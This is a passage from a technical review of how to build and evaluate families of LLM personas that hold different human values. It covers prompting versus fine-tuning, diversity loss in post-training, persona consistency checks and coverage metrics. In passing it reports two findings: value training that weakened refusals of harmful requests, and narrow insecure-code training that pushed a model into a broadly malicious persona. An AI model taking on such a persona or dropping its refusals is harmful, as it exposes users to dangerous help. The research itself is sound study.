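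The researchers tested it on World Values Survey respondents whose data they had kept out of training. Given up to 21 of a respondent's answers, the tuned version of Qwen3 14B predicted 44.3% of the answers correctly, compared with 41.1% for the base model and 40.6% for the ordinary post-trained one. With Gemma 3 12B, the tuned version was only half a point more accurate than the base model, but its probabilities were much better than the post-trained model's. The reported losses imply that the tuned version gave a respondent's real answer a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 26%, compared with 22% for the base model and under 2% for the post-trained one. The post-trained model often put nearly all its probability on an answer that the person didn't give.

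### Learning from contrasting replies

The source of the examples can matter more than their number. Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed people in five countries, also tested whether a model can learn a value from the kind of data developers usually collect. They prepared three sets of candidate replies to prompts from PRISM: independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and contrasting replies that Llama wrote together. For each of the four Inglehart–Welzel values, such as traditional values, GPT-4o chose the reply that expressed the value best. The researchers then tried four ways of teaching that value to two Llama models.

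| Method | How it uses the chosen replies |
|---|---|
| Prompt steering | Puts ten prompts and their chosen replies in front of the user's message |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains the model to write the chosen replies |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Makes the chosen reply more likely relative to a rejected one |
| Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) | Has the model write several replies, scores them against a candidate reply, and makes the better ones more likely |

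GPT-4o then compared each adapted model's replies with the original model's. A 50% win rate means the model learned nothing. With ordinary samples, the fine-tuned models' win rates stayed close to 50%, even when the samples came from 21 models. With contrasting replies from Llama alone, their win rates rose to roughly 70–90%, and prompt steering also improved.

When all the candidate replies are secular, GPT-4o still has to pick one as the most traditional, so its choice reflects tiny differences that teach the model little. Contrasting replies also helped with secular-rational and self-expression values, even though ordinary samples express these all the time, because preference training relies on differences between replies and so needs examples of the opposite value too.

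Llama wrote the contrasting replies itself, so a study that fine-tuned only on ordinary preference data would underestimate what fine-tuning can reach and attribute a fault in the data to the model.

Like the steerability index, a win rate doesn't show where the model ends up. If the original model scores 0.80 on the secular scale for every prompt and the tuned one scores 0.75, the tuned model wins every comparison for traditional values but is still far from a person who scores 0.30. GPT-4o also both chose the training replies and judged the results. If GPT-4o scores a formal tone as traditional, a model could win by becoming more formal. Zhang and colleagues fairly reply that using one judge throughout isolates the effect of the candidates, but the win rates still don't measure coverage of real people.

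### Prompting, training and both

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) directly compared the two ways of making a persona. They defined values as traits that a reply can express, and chose 15 of them, including honesty, justice, curiosity and deception. From four existing preference datasets, they picked pairs in which only one reply expressed a given value, and always rewarded that reply. They trained eight open models with DPO for five passes over the data, using rank-4 LoRA. They then gave each model 6,360 writing prompts on political issues and had a language model list the values in each reply.

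The table shows how often replies expressed the intended value, averaged over all 15 values.

| Starting models | No intervention | Prompt | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three base models | 1.6% | 1.6% | 8.2% | 24.1% |
| Five post-trained models | 2.8% | 34.4% | 4.2% | 39.2% |

An instruction had no effect on the base models, because they haven't learned to follow instructions. In the post-trained models, a one-line instruction raised the rate far more than training did. Combining the instruction with training gave the highest rate in all eight models.

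The table's fine-tuning results come from a single value of $\beta$, the DPO setting that controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point, so they don't show that fine-tuning reaches less than prompting. The table uses the common default of 0.1. With $\beta=0.01$ and the prompt kept in place, the share of replies expressing fairness rose from 47% to 82%, and the share expressing privacy rose from 15% to 50%.

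The theory behind DPO shows why $\beta$ matters so much. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the starting model's probabilities and $r$ is the reward, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model gives the grieving user a religious reply 4% of the time, and the reward for religious replies is 1 higher than for secular ones. With $\beta=1$, the share of religious replies rises to 10%. With $\beta=0.5$ it rises to 24%, and with $\beta=0.1$ to 99.9%. But if the starting model writes a religious reply once in a million times, even $\beta=0.1$ raises the share to only about 2%. Real training rarely reaches this ideal, but the calculation shows that a budget has to state $\beta$, and that the reach of preference training depends on how often the starting model already gives the rewarded replies.

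Arora and colleagues found almost no change on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, but those results use $\beta=0.1$. They don't show how much ability the models lost at $\beta=0.01$, where the models expressed the values most strongly, so they give only one point on a budget curve.

More training data didn't reliably make a value appear more often. Justice had 3,590 training pairs and appeared in about half of the replies at $\beta=0.1$, while curiosity had 15,758 pairs and appeared in 14%. Essays about politics offer more occasions for justice than for curiosity, which may explain part of the difference. The labels were also unreliable, as human annotators saw curiosity in only 54% of the sampled replies that the labelling model had marked as curious.

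Training for one value also changed others. Models trained for justice expressed more fairness, and training for any of the 15 values made replies more validating of the user. Training for creativity reduced refusals of harmful requests more than training for violence or deception did. Side effects like these make some combinations of values harder to reach, so the budget's limits need to account for them.

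These percentages count how often a value appears, so they don't show a persona's position in a value space. A reply can mention both justice and tradition without showing which one the persona would give up for the other.

### Training one model to present several views

A developer could also spend the budget on a single model that gives several views in every reply. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) applies this approach to models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The training data paired social situations with at least five perspectives each. A separate model measured the similarity between sentences, and an algorithm matched each perspective in a reply to at most one reference perspective.

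The reward combined two fractions, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Coverage was the share of reference perspectives that the reply matched. Uniqueness was the share of the reply's own perspectives that were distinct, which stops a model from earning credit by padding its list. Suppose a reply lists six perspectives, one of which repeats another, and matches four of the five reference perspectives. It scores $4/5$ for coverage and $5/6$ for uniqueness.

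On new situations, the trained version of Qwen2.5 3B scored 46.7 out of 100 on a test of whether replies expressed the reference perspectives. The original model scored 27.2 when asked for several views and 16.6 when not. Fine-tuning therefore raised the score much more than this prompt did, although a better prompt might have closed some of the gap. A machine wrote the perspectives in the dataset before people reviewed them, so views that the machine didn't generate are missing from both the training and the test.

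A model like this lists several perspectives in a single reply (Overton pluralism), which may not suit someone who wants a chaplain. It could still help build a persona family, because each perspective is a candidate for a persona.

### Whether post-training shrinks the range

Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, and post-training may already have narrowed what that model can become. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) reported that models trained on human or AI preferences were generally less diverse than similar models without that training. The study simulated populations by changing the persona in the prompt or the randomness setting, then asked the models which colour goes with a word such as "chalk" and which of two animals or politicians is more like a third. None of the models matched human diversity on colours. However, these tasks have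 little to do with values, and all the models had about 7 billion parameters.

Earlier that year, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, offered a more reassuring explanation for similar findings. They compared Llama 2 with its chat version on questions that divide people. The base model tended to answer yes or no, while the chat version more often presented both sides in one long reply. The content that the chat version left out was usually unhelpful. On this account, the apparent loss of variety comes mostly from removing bad answers and combining good ones. They could also get the base model to reply much like the chat model by prompting it with example replies and hints about wording.

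That is good for someone who wants information, but a persona has to take one side and keep to it. A model that always presents both sides may have kept all the arguments but become worse at committing to one side.

Newer evidence suggests both accounts are partly right. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from every stage of post-training. They drew 16 replies to each prompt from 13 checkpoints, on 15 tasks, and measured how far apart the replies were in meaning. The three middle columns show each change as a share of the base model's diversity.

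| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The researchers attribute much of the early drop in the Think version's diversity to its training data, which came from only two other models. Its diversity fell by 78% on PRISM's questions, many of which concern values. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its diversity but was less capable, solving 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems compared with 93% for Think.

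On tasks with checkable answers, the team could separate the variety lost because there were fewer mistakes from the variety lost among correct answers. The share of the drop that remained among correct answers ranged from under 10% on one programming test to 83% on a test of following instructions. The method can't make this distinction for values, because it needs a correct answer.

A drop in diversity doesn't necessarily mean a drop in reach either. These were default replies, with no persona in the prompt, and Karouzos and colleagues point out that they can't tell from their measures which perspectives disappeared. The Instruct version also started from the already narrowed Think model, and further supervised fine-tuning on broader data restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity.

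The order of training may still make some positions hard to reach. According to *Value Drifts* (2025), DPO strongly amplifies stances that supervised fine-tuning has already made likely, but only partly shifts a model towards stances that conflict with that earlier training. The formula for $\pi^*$ predicts both effects.

I would not assume that base models can reach a wider range of values than post-trained models, or the reverse. Post-training makes default replies more alike and, as Sorensen and colleagues found, often makes models worse at picking up a person's outlook from examples. But it also makes them follow an instruction to express a value, which base models don't do. A study with enough money should build one family of personas from a base model and another from its post-trained version, then compare their coverage at equal budgets.

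### Whether personas share an inherited structure

If fine-tuning mostly moves a model among characters it learned in pretraining, then some positions should be easy to reach and others very hard. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) mapped the characters inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

1. They listed 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and wrote five prompts for each.
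2. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role.
3. A language model discarded the responses that didn't play the role.
4. The researchers averaged the model's internal activations over the remaining responses to get a vector for each role, with separate vectors for full and partial role-play.
5. Principal component analysis then found the directions along which these vectors differed most.

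Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance between roles. The largest component ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles like reviewer and consultant, with the default assistant near the reviewer and consultant end. This component was similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

The team repeated the analysis on Gemma's base model and got nearly identical components. They also strengthened, in two base models, the direction that points towards the assistant in post-trained models. The base models then continued the words "My job is to" more often as therapists and consultants and less often with a religious purpose. Post-training thus seems to build the assistant partly out of human characters already in the base model.

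Other work is consistent with this. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, the directions for character traits moved most in early pretraining and then gradually settled. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss cases where training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, pushed a model into a broadly malicious persona. This makes sense if the training selects a character who would write such code, but would be odd if fine-tuning installed each behaviour separately.

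None of this proves that fine-tuning is confined to an inherited structure. The researchers compared components in only one model, and they fed its base version responses written by the post-trained version instead of having it play the roles itself. Any model that understands English will process a ghost's speech differently from a consultant's, so the components may be similar only because both versions process the same text in a similar way.

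The small number of components is also less restrictive than it seems. It depends on which 275 roles the researchers included, and the remaining 30% of the variance could contain the differences that matter most here. The vectors for a devout nurse and a secular nurse may be much closer together than those for a nurse and a ghost, yet the two nurses may want opposite replies to a message about a loss. Even if fine-tuning adds no new directions, it might move a persona further along an existing one than any prompt can.

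A direct test would fine-tune personas for people whom prompting failed to reach. Let $\Delta$ be the resulting change in the model's average activations on a fixed set of texts, and $P$ the projection onto the base model's main components. The share of the change that lies within the inherited structure is

$$\frac{\lVert P\Delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}.$$

In a space of 5,000 dimensions, 19 components would contain on average about 0.4% of the squared length of a random change. If they contained 80% for the change made by fine-tuning, that would be strong evidence that fine-tuning reuses what pretraining built. The study should also train some personas on arbitrary combinations of values that no group of people holds. If those personas need far more data than the others to reach the same accuracy, the inherited structure limits which values a developer can afford to train, though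 a large enough budget might overcome that limit.

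## Checking that a persona keeps its values outside the test

A persona's measured position is useful only if it predicts how the persona will reply to users. A persona that matches a person's questionnaire answers but otherwise replies like the starting model shouldn't count as covering that person. Researchers can catch such cases by rewording and reordering the questions, replacing them with open-ended requests, holding long conversations with the persona, and measuring the values nobody asked it to change.

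### Reworded and reordered questions

The easiest check is to repeat the questionnaire with superficial changes. *CAPE* (2025), a framework for testing the personality of language models, varies the temperature, the instructions, the wording of the items, and the wording and order of the options, with three versions of each. For example, "Worry about things" becomes "Stress over issues", and the options appear in forward, reverse or scrambled order. If such changes shift a persona's position by more than the coverage tolerance, that position is too unstable to compare with a person's. A persona that can see its earlier answers may stay consistent by copying them, so at least one repeat should start in a new conversation.

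Most personas score consistently when the questions are reordered, but averages can hide the exceptions. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had models play 75 well-known people and fictional characters and complete a personality questionnaire five times in shuffled order. All five runs gave the same score for 61% of the trait scores, but the largest disagreement was 2.67 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

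People don't repeat themselves perfectly either, so the standard should come from people. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, compared personas with Americans who answered 14 political questions twice, ten days apart. They measured

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{V_{\text{between}}}{V_{\text{between}}+V_{\text{within}}},$$

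where $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the personas' average answers and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the typical variance of one persona's repeated answers. If the two are equal, reliability is 0.5 and half of the apparent variety is noise.

Developers often try to make personas more varied by raising the temperature, adding a life story or telling the model that real people hold mixed views. On Qwen3.8-27B, personas made in these ways reached only 33–59% of human reliability. A family of such personas can seem to cover many people when each persona is actually shifting between positions. Bang and colleagues reached 95% of human reliability by giving each persona fixed value priorities and fixed departures from its party's line, then adjusting its answer probabilities to make it more decisive.

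### Open-ended requests

A persona may repeat its answers reliably because it recognises what the questionnaire measures. Song and colleagues tested whether questionnaire scores carry over to everyday requests. They took 104 real queries, each with five possible replies, and used ratings from 681 people to link the replies to Schwartz's values. They computed how likely each of eight models was to write each reply. Two versions of Schwartz's questionnaire ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. The ranking based on replies correlated only weakly with either questionnaire, at about 0.3.

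Personas showed the same gap between questionnaire answers and replies. The team told seven models to act as members of groups such as young or right-wing people, and compared the resulting shifts with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey. On a cosine scale, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the shifts averaged 0.60 on the longer questionnaire and −0.03 on the replies. The right-wing persona scored 0.70 on the questionnaire but −0.69 on the replies, while the left-wing one scored 0.86 and 0.65. This pattern is consistent with both prompts pushing the models' replies in roughly the same direction. A detailed description of a person might work better than the one-word labels used here. The models also chose among fixed replies instead of writing their own.

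Tests of behaviour are also discouraging. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told models to be agreeable. The instruction strongly raised the models' self-reported agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95) but hardly changed how often they gave in to a user's opinion on a moral dilemma (0.03). However, broad traits predict specific actions poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.2.

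In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards particular tasks. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the models' stated intentions about giving in to others had a correlation of 0.47 with their behaviour. In separate conversations, the correlation was −0.07, so the models had apparently been following their own earlier answers. For honesty about their confidence, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Persona prompts made the self-reports more consistent across conversations, but they didn't create a link to behaviour in any of the nine models that lacked one. Researchers should therefore give the questionnaire and the open-ended requests in separate conversations.

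Zhang, Tan and colleagues found some evidence that personas do keep their values outside the questionnaire. They compared each persona's questionnaire profile with its choices in 30 everyday scenarios and its answers to 18 open-ended prompts. For the well-known personas, the average correlations were between 0.74 and 0.92, depending on how the prompt described the persona. But the open-ended prompts asked personas to recount how they had behaved, which is closer to self-description than to advising a user.

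Correlations also ignore shifts that matter for coverage. Suppose three personas score 2, 3 and 4 on a questionnaire and 1, 2 and 3 in their replies. The correlation is a perfect 1, although every persona has moved by a point. Lin's concordance coefficient,

$$\frac{2s_{xy}}{s_x^2+s_y^2+(\bar x-\bar y)^2},$$

penalises the shift and gives 0.57. (Here $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are the variances, $s_{xy}$ is the covariance, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the means.) When the researchers compared personas with one another on each trait, the average correlation between questionnaire and open-ended scores was 0.71 for the well-known personas, but the concordance was 0.59. For personas inferred from one set of anonymous chats, the figures were 0.59 and 0.42.

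The measured values also depend on the choice of requests. In *STONIC* (2026), a study of how to profile models' values, conformity ranked ninth of Schwartz's ten values in one format and first in another. Even with the format fixed, security ranked first in some collections of scenarios, and benevolence or conformity in others. The safest choice is to test with requests like those users will send.

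### Whether trained values carry over to behaviour

Fine-tuning might change behaviour more deeply than a prompt does. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested this by fine-tuning models on questionnaire data alone. They wrote 594 short descriptions of Schwartz's values, such as wanting to set high standards and meet them, and had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rate each one from 1 to 6. To weaken a value, they changed the ratings of its descriptions to 1, kept the model's own ratings for the other nine values, and fine-tuned the model on these ratings. A control model got the same training with no ratings changed.

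The training worked very well as measured by the questionnaire. On new descriptions, the target value's rating fell by an average of 2.26 to 2.57 points, depending on the model, while ratings of the other values changed by only 0.18 to 0.56.

The researchers then gave the models Reddit posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For each post, GPT-4o had labelled the value at stake and the verdicts that people with high and low commitment to it would give. Two annotators who checked a sample found most of the labels reasonable. The score was

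$$\text{gain}=\Delta p_{\text{low}}-\Delta p_{\text{high}}+\tfrac12\,\Delta p_{\text{other}},$$

where each $\Delta p$ is the change in a verdict's probability compared with the control model. The average gains were 5.1% for Falcon3, 10.6% for Llama 3.1 and 18.5% for Qwen3. These sound larger than they are, because probability that moves from the "high" verdict to the "low" one counts twice. A shift of about nine percentage points would be enough to produce Qwen3's gain.

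Five values, including security and benevolence, carried over beyond the questionnaire in all three models. Conformity carried over in none, even though its questionnaire ratings had fallen. Nie and colleagues attributed this partly to wording, because three-quarters of the conformity descriptions used words such as "follow" and "rules", and few described doing anything active. After they rewrote the descriptions in more active language, the gains for conformity rose from slightly negative to between 2.0% and 3.6%. Rewriting three other values in the language of restraint weakened their effect in every model.

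As with prompting, training models to strengthen a value had much less effect than training them to weaken it. In a text-based game, models trained to care less about achievement scored fewer points, while training models to care less about power had mixed effects. Both tests offered fixed choices, so they don't show whether the trained values would appear in free-form advice.

High accuracy on the question format a model was trained on is even weaker evidence that a persona keeps its values outside the test. In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models to pick the answer that fits a given perspective. Llama 3 8B reached 81.1% accuracy on one dataset and 72.3% on another, but both the training and the tests used multiple-choice questions.

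### Long conversations

A persona can pass these checks in its first reply and later drift back towards the starting model's manner, and repeating the questionnaire may not reveal the drift. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), models played students with ADHD in long unscripted conversations. Their self-reports stayed stable while observers' ratings of the persona declined. Questionnaire scores can also change without good reason. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), scores hardly changed between conversations but rose during a neutral nine-exchange dialogue for four of five models. The check should therefore score both the persona's replies and its questionnaire answers, early and late in the same conversation.

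In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), reminders that repeated the persona's description or asked the model to reflect on it slowed the decline by 22–38%. Reminders about specific behaviours, given only when drift passed a threshold, slowed it by 87%. A developer who plans to use either kind of reminder should include it in the test and in the stated method for making the family.

### Values that nobody asked to change

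A prompt for more tradition may also make a persona less caring. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, separate this kind of error from moving too far or not far enough. Let $z_0$ be the starting position, $z^*$ the requested position and $\hat z$ the position reached. The error $z^*-\hat z$ has a part $e_\parallel$ along the requested move and a part $e_\perp$ at right angles to it. Then

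$$\text{miscalibration}=\frac{\lVert e_\parallel\rVert}{\lVert z^*-z_0\rVert},\qquad
\text{side effects}=\frac{\lVert e_\perp\rVert}{\lVert \hat z-z_0\rVert}.$$

Suppose a model scores 1 on tradition and 5 on universalism. A developer asks for 6 on tradition with universalism unchanged, and gets a persona with 5 on tradition and 2 on universalism. The persona fell 1 point short of the requested 5-point move, so miscalibration is $1/5=0.2$. It moved a total distance of $\sqrt{4^2+3^2}=5$ points, and universalism changed by 3, so side effects are $3/5=0.6$. A test of tradition alone would place the persona 1 point from its target, but the distance across both values is $\sqrt{1^2+3^2}\approx3.2$.

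This persona may still suit a traditional person who cares little about strangers. Side effects therefore don't distort coverage as long as the study measures every value and uses the persona's actual position. Some side effects fit Schwartz's circle of values, such as a fall in stimulation when tradition rises.

Chang and colleagues tested text rewriting instead of values, which let them measure results with fixed formulas for reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length. Larger models were better calibrated, but side effects stayed high. Even the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median side effect of 0.718. More detailed prompts didn't solve the problem. Requests for unusual combinations, such as text that is harder to read but less formal, produced larger errors than requests for common ones.

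The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning on two of the attributes, reading difficulty and formality. The table shows averages on new texts for requests to change one attribute and leave the other alone.

| Version | Total error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
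| Trained to reduce total error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on total error fixed most of the miscalibration but none of the side effects. The comparison slightly favors the original model, which copied 13% of the texts unchanged and so caused no side effects in them. Training also closed the gap between common and unusual combinations, but mainly by raising the side effects of the common ones from 0.216 to 0.322. Those of the unusual ones fell only from 0.330 to 0.317, though Chang and colleagues count the closed gap as progress.

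### When every answer matches but the combinations don't

Checking values one at a time can also miss errors in how those values combine. Here are made-up answers from 100 people and from two families of 100 personas.

| Wants religious comfort? | Thinks children should obey? | People | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Yes | No | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 10 | 50 | 0 |
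| No | No | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| **Total "yes" to religious comfort** | | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Total "yes" to obedience** | | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Both families match people perfectly on each question taken separately. But if a persona has to agree with a person on both questions to cover them, family A covers only 20 people and family B covers 80. The correlation between the two answers is 0.6 for people, −1 for family A and 1 for family B.

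Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, looked for this problem in 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They simulated ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, by prompting a small model or using versions of it fine-tuned on Reddit posts from each group. On individual questions, the fine-tuned versions came closer to people's answers than the prompted model did for eight of the ten groups.

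To study relations between answers, the team averaged each group's answers and computed the correlation between every pair of questions across the ten groups. They then measured how closely the correlations in the simulated data matched those in the human data. Prompting scored 0.158 and fine-tuning 0.090, compared with 0.999 for two random halves of the human data and about 0 for shuffled answers. Fine-tuning was better on single questions but worse on the relations between them, though neither method did well. The study used one small model, and its correlations are between group averages, so they don't show which combinations of answers individual personas give.

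Bang and colleagues compared individuals, and their personas resembled family B. The personas' answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's answers, which suggests that such a family will miss many people with mixed views. Raising the sampling temperature weakens these correlations, but only by making each persona less consistent.

A simple statistical model is a useful benchmark. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 language models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and scored how closely the answers reproduced the patterns in a workplace survey. The best language model scored 0.81, while a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that learns from other respondents how answers vary together, scored 0.82.

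A wrong correlation doesn't necessarily reduce coverage, because coverage needs only one suitable persona per person. If family A had 10, 40, 40 and 10 personas in the four rows, its correlation would be −0.6, but it would still cover everybody. A mismatched correlation is a reason to look for missing combinations.

### How much coverage to subtract

A simple rule is to count a persona only where its position repeats across formats within the matching distance. If $p_j$ is persona $j$'s position on the original questionnaire and $p_j^{(f)}$ its position in format $f$, the persona counts when

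$$\max_f d\big(p_j,p_j^{(f)}\big)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance used for coverage. Each position should include every value, so that side effects show up in the distance, and should average several runs, so that noise alone doesn't disqualify a persona.

When a persona fails the check, the family stops covering exactly the people who have no other suitable persona, so no fixed penalty is needed. Suppose the fine-tuned family that covered 740 of 1,000 people contains 40 personas.

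| Personas counted | Number | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| All, on the original questionnaire | 40 | 740 |
| Position repeats on reworded questions | 36 | 720 |
| It also repeats in open-ended requests | 24 | 560 |
| It also repeats late in long conversations | 21 | 520 |

The family loses nearly half of its personas, but its coverage falls by only 30%, from 740 to 520, because many people matched more than one persona. The study should report 520 as its coverage and publish the 740 beside it. If it ran no checks beyond the questionnaire, it should call the 740 "questionnaire coverage".

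Sometimes researchers can check only a random sample of personas. If a share $q$ of them passes and failures are independent, a person with $m$ matching personas keeps at least one with probability $1-(1-q)^m$. For $q=0.6$, that is 60% with one match and 84% with two, so multiplying 740 by 0.6 gives a cautious estimate of 444. But failures may cluster in one kind of persona, as they did for conformity in Nie and colleagues' experiment, and everyone who depends on that kind would then lose their match. The sample should therefore include personas from every part of the value space.

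The rule is lenient because it allows a person who is $\varepsilon$ away from a persona on the questionnaire to be up to $2\varepsilon$ away in another format. It can also be too strict, since people's actions don't always match their questionnaire answers. Both problems disappear if some of the human reference sample also completes the open-ended tasks. A persona then covers a person if their questionnaire answers are close and their open-ended replies are also close, even if both shift between the two formats.

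## Computing coverage against a human sample

After dropping the personas that fail these checks, researchers can count the people the remaining personas cover. The examples so far have used one matching distance for everybody. Ideally, this distance is based on how much a person's answers vary between two occasions, but many datasets have only one set of answers per person, so researchers often base it on how much answers differ between people.

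Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, introduced the standard version to check whether image generators produce the full variety of real pictures. It draws a neighbourhood around each person $h_i$, with a radius $r_k(h_i)$ equal to the distance from that person to their $k$-th nearest other person in the sample. For $N$ people and $M$ personas at positions $p_1,\dots,p_M$,

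$$\text{coverage}=\frac1N\,\#\{\,i:\ \min_j d(h_i,p_j)\le r_k(h_i)\,\},$$

$$\text{in-support rate}=\frac1M\,\#\{\,j:\ d(h_i,p_j)\le r_k(h_i)\ \text{for some } i\,\}.$$

The only change from the earlier coverage formula is that each person has their own radius. A persona is in support if it lies in at least one person's neighbourhood. Adding a persona never lowers coverage but can lower the in-support rate.

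The neighbourhoods must be drawn around people, not personas. An older measure, called recall, draws a neighbourhood around each persona that reaches its nearest other personas. For example, suppose six people are at 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 9 on some scale, and two personas are at 4 and 13. The personas are 9 apart, so the neighbourhood of the one at 4 contains all six people, and recall is 100%. Coverage is zero by the formula above with $k=1$.

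### A worked example

This example uses three personas, at 1.5, 2.5 and 5, with the same six people. With $k=1$, each person's radius is the distance to the nearest other person.

| Person at | Radius | Distance to nearest persona | Covered? | Distance after adding a persona at 7.2 | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | No | 1.5 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 | Yes |
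| 6 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | No | 0.2 | Yes |
| 9 | 2 | 4 | No | 1.8 | Yes |

The three personas cover three of the six people, and all three are in support. Adding the fourth persona, at 7.2, raises coverage to five of six. It is close to the person at 7, but the person at 9 counts as covered only because nobody else is nearby, which makes their radius twice as wide as anyone else's. With a fixed radius of 1, the four personas cover four people, excluding the person at 9.

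The nearest-neighbour rule is therefore easiest to satisfy for people with unusual values, who are also the most likely to lack a suitable persona. Wide radii also distort the in-support rate. A persona at 11 lies beyond every person in the sample, but it counts as in support because it is 2 away from the person at 9, which is within that person's radius.

*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) deals with the second problem by capping every radius at the median, which here is 1, so the persona at 11 falls outside. The paper doesn't cap the radii for coverage, so that every neighbourhood holds the same number of real examples. That suits tests of whether a generator reproduces a distribution, but a user's distance from other people doesn't show how poor a match that user will accept. For a persona family, a single radius is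 the better main measure, with the nearest-neighbour version reported beside it for comparison with other studies.

Coverage also depends on $k$. With $k=2$, the original three personas cover five people in the same sample instead of three.

### What a sample of real people would score

It is tempting to read coverage as a mark out of 100%, but a fresh sample of real people usually wouldn't get full marks. Suppose the $M$ "personas" are in fact people drawn from the same population as the $N$ people in the reference sample. A person goes uncovered only if their $k$ nearest neighbours, among everyone in both samples, all come from the reference sample. Since every ordering of the neighbours is equally likely, Naeem and colleagues could compute the expected coverage exactly:

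$$E[\text{coverage}]=1-\frac{(N-1)(N-2)\cdots(N-k)}{(M+N-1)(M+N-2)\cdots(M+N-k)}\approx 1-\Big(\frac{N}{N+M}\Big)^k.$$

The result doesn't depend on the shape of the population or the number of scales, as long as no distances tie. With two samples of 10,000 and $k=5$, the result is 96.9%, which is why Naeem and colleagues recommend those settings.

Persona families are much smaller. If 1,000 people form the reference sample and $k=5$, another 40 people drawn at random would cover only about 18% of them, so a family of 40 personas that covers 30% does better than 40 random people. Raising the expected score to 95% would take a $k$ of roughly 75, which would make the neighbourhoods so wide that a match would mean little. It is more useful to keep the radius small and compare the family with an equal number of real people.

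Salvy and colleagues also convert raw scores to a scale that is easier to interpret, where 0.7 means that the generated set does as well as a mixture of 70% real examples and 30% useless ones. Solving the formula above for $M$ similarly converts a coverage score into the number of random people who would be expected to cover as much.

Such corrections don't make the measures fully trustworthy. *Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed* (Räisä et al., 2025) tested the existing measures of this type with a set of simple checks, and every measure failed many of them. Salvy and colleagues report that their newer measures do well on the same checks. Researchers studying personas can run their own basic check by replacing a known share of good personas with nonsense ones and seeing whether the scores fall as they should.

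### Clustering and dimension

Coverage measures whether a persona reached each person, but it doesn't describe the rest of the family. Two other measures help explain a coverage figure.

The first is the Hopkins statistic, which detects clustering. A researcher drops random probe points into the value space and measures the distance $u$ from each probe to the nearest persona. For an equal number of randomly chosen personas, the researcher measures the distance $w$ to the nearest other persona. Then

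$$H=\frac{\sum u}{\sum u+\sum w}.$$

If the personas are scattered at random, the two kinds of distance are similar and $H$ is about 0.5. If the personas form tight clumps, they are close to one another while most probes land in the gaps. For example, if the average distance is 3 points from a probe to the nearest persona and 1 point between neighbouring personas, $H$ is 0.75. Evenly spaced personas push $H$ towards 0.

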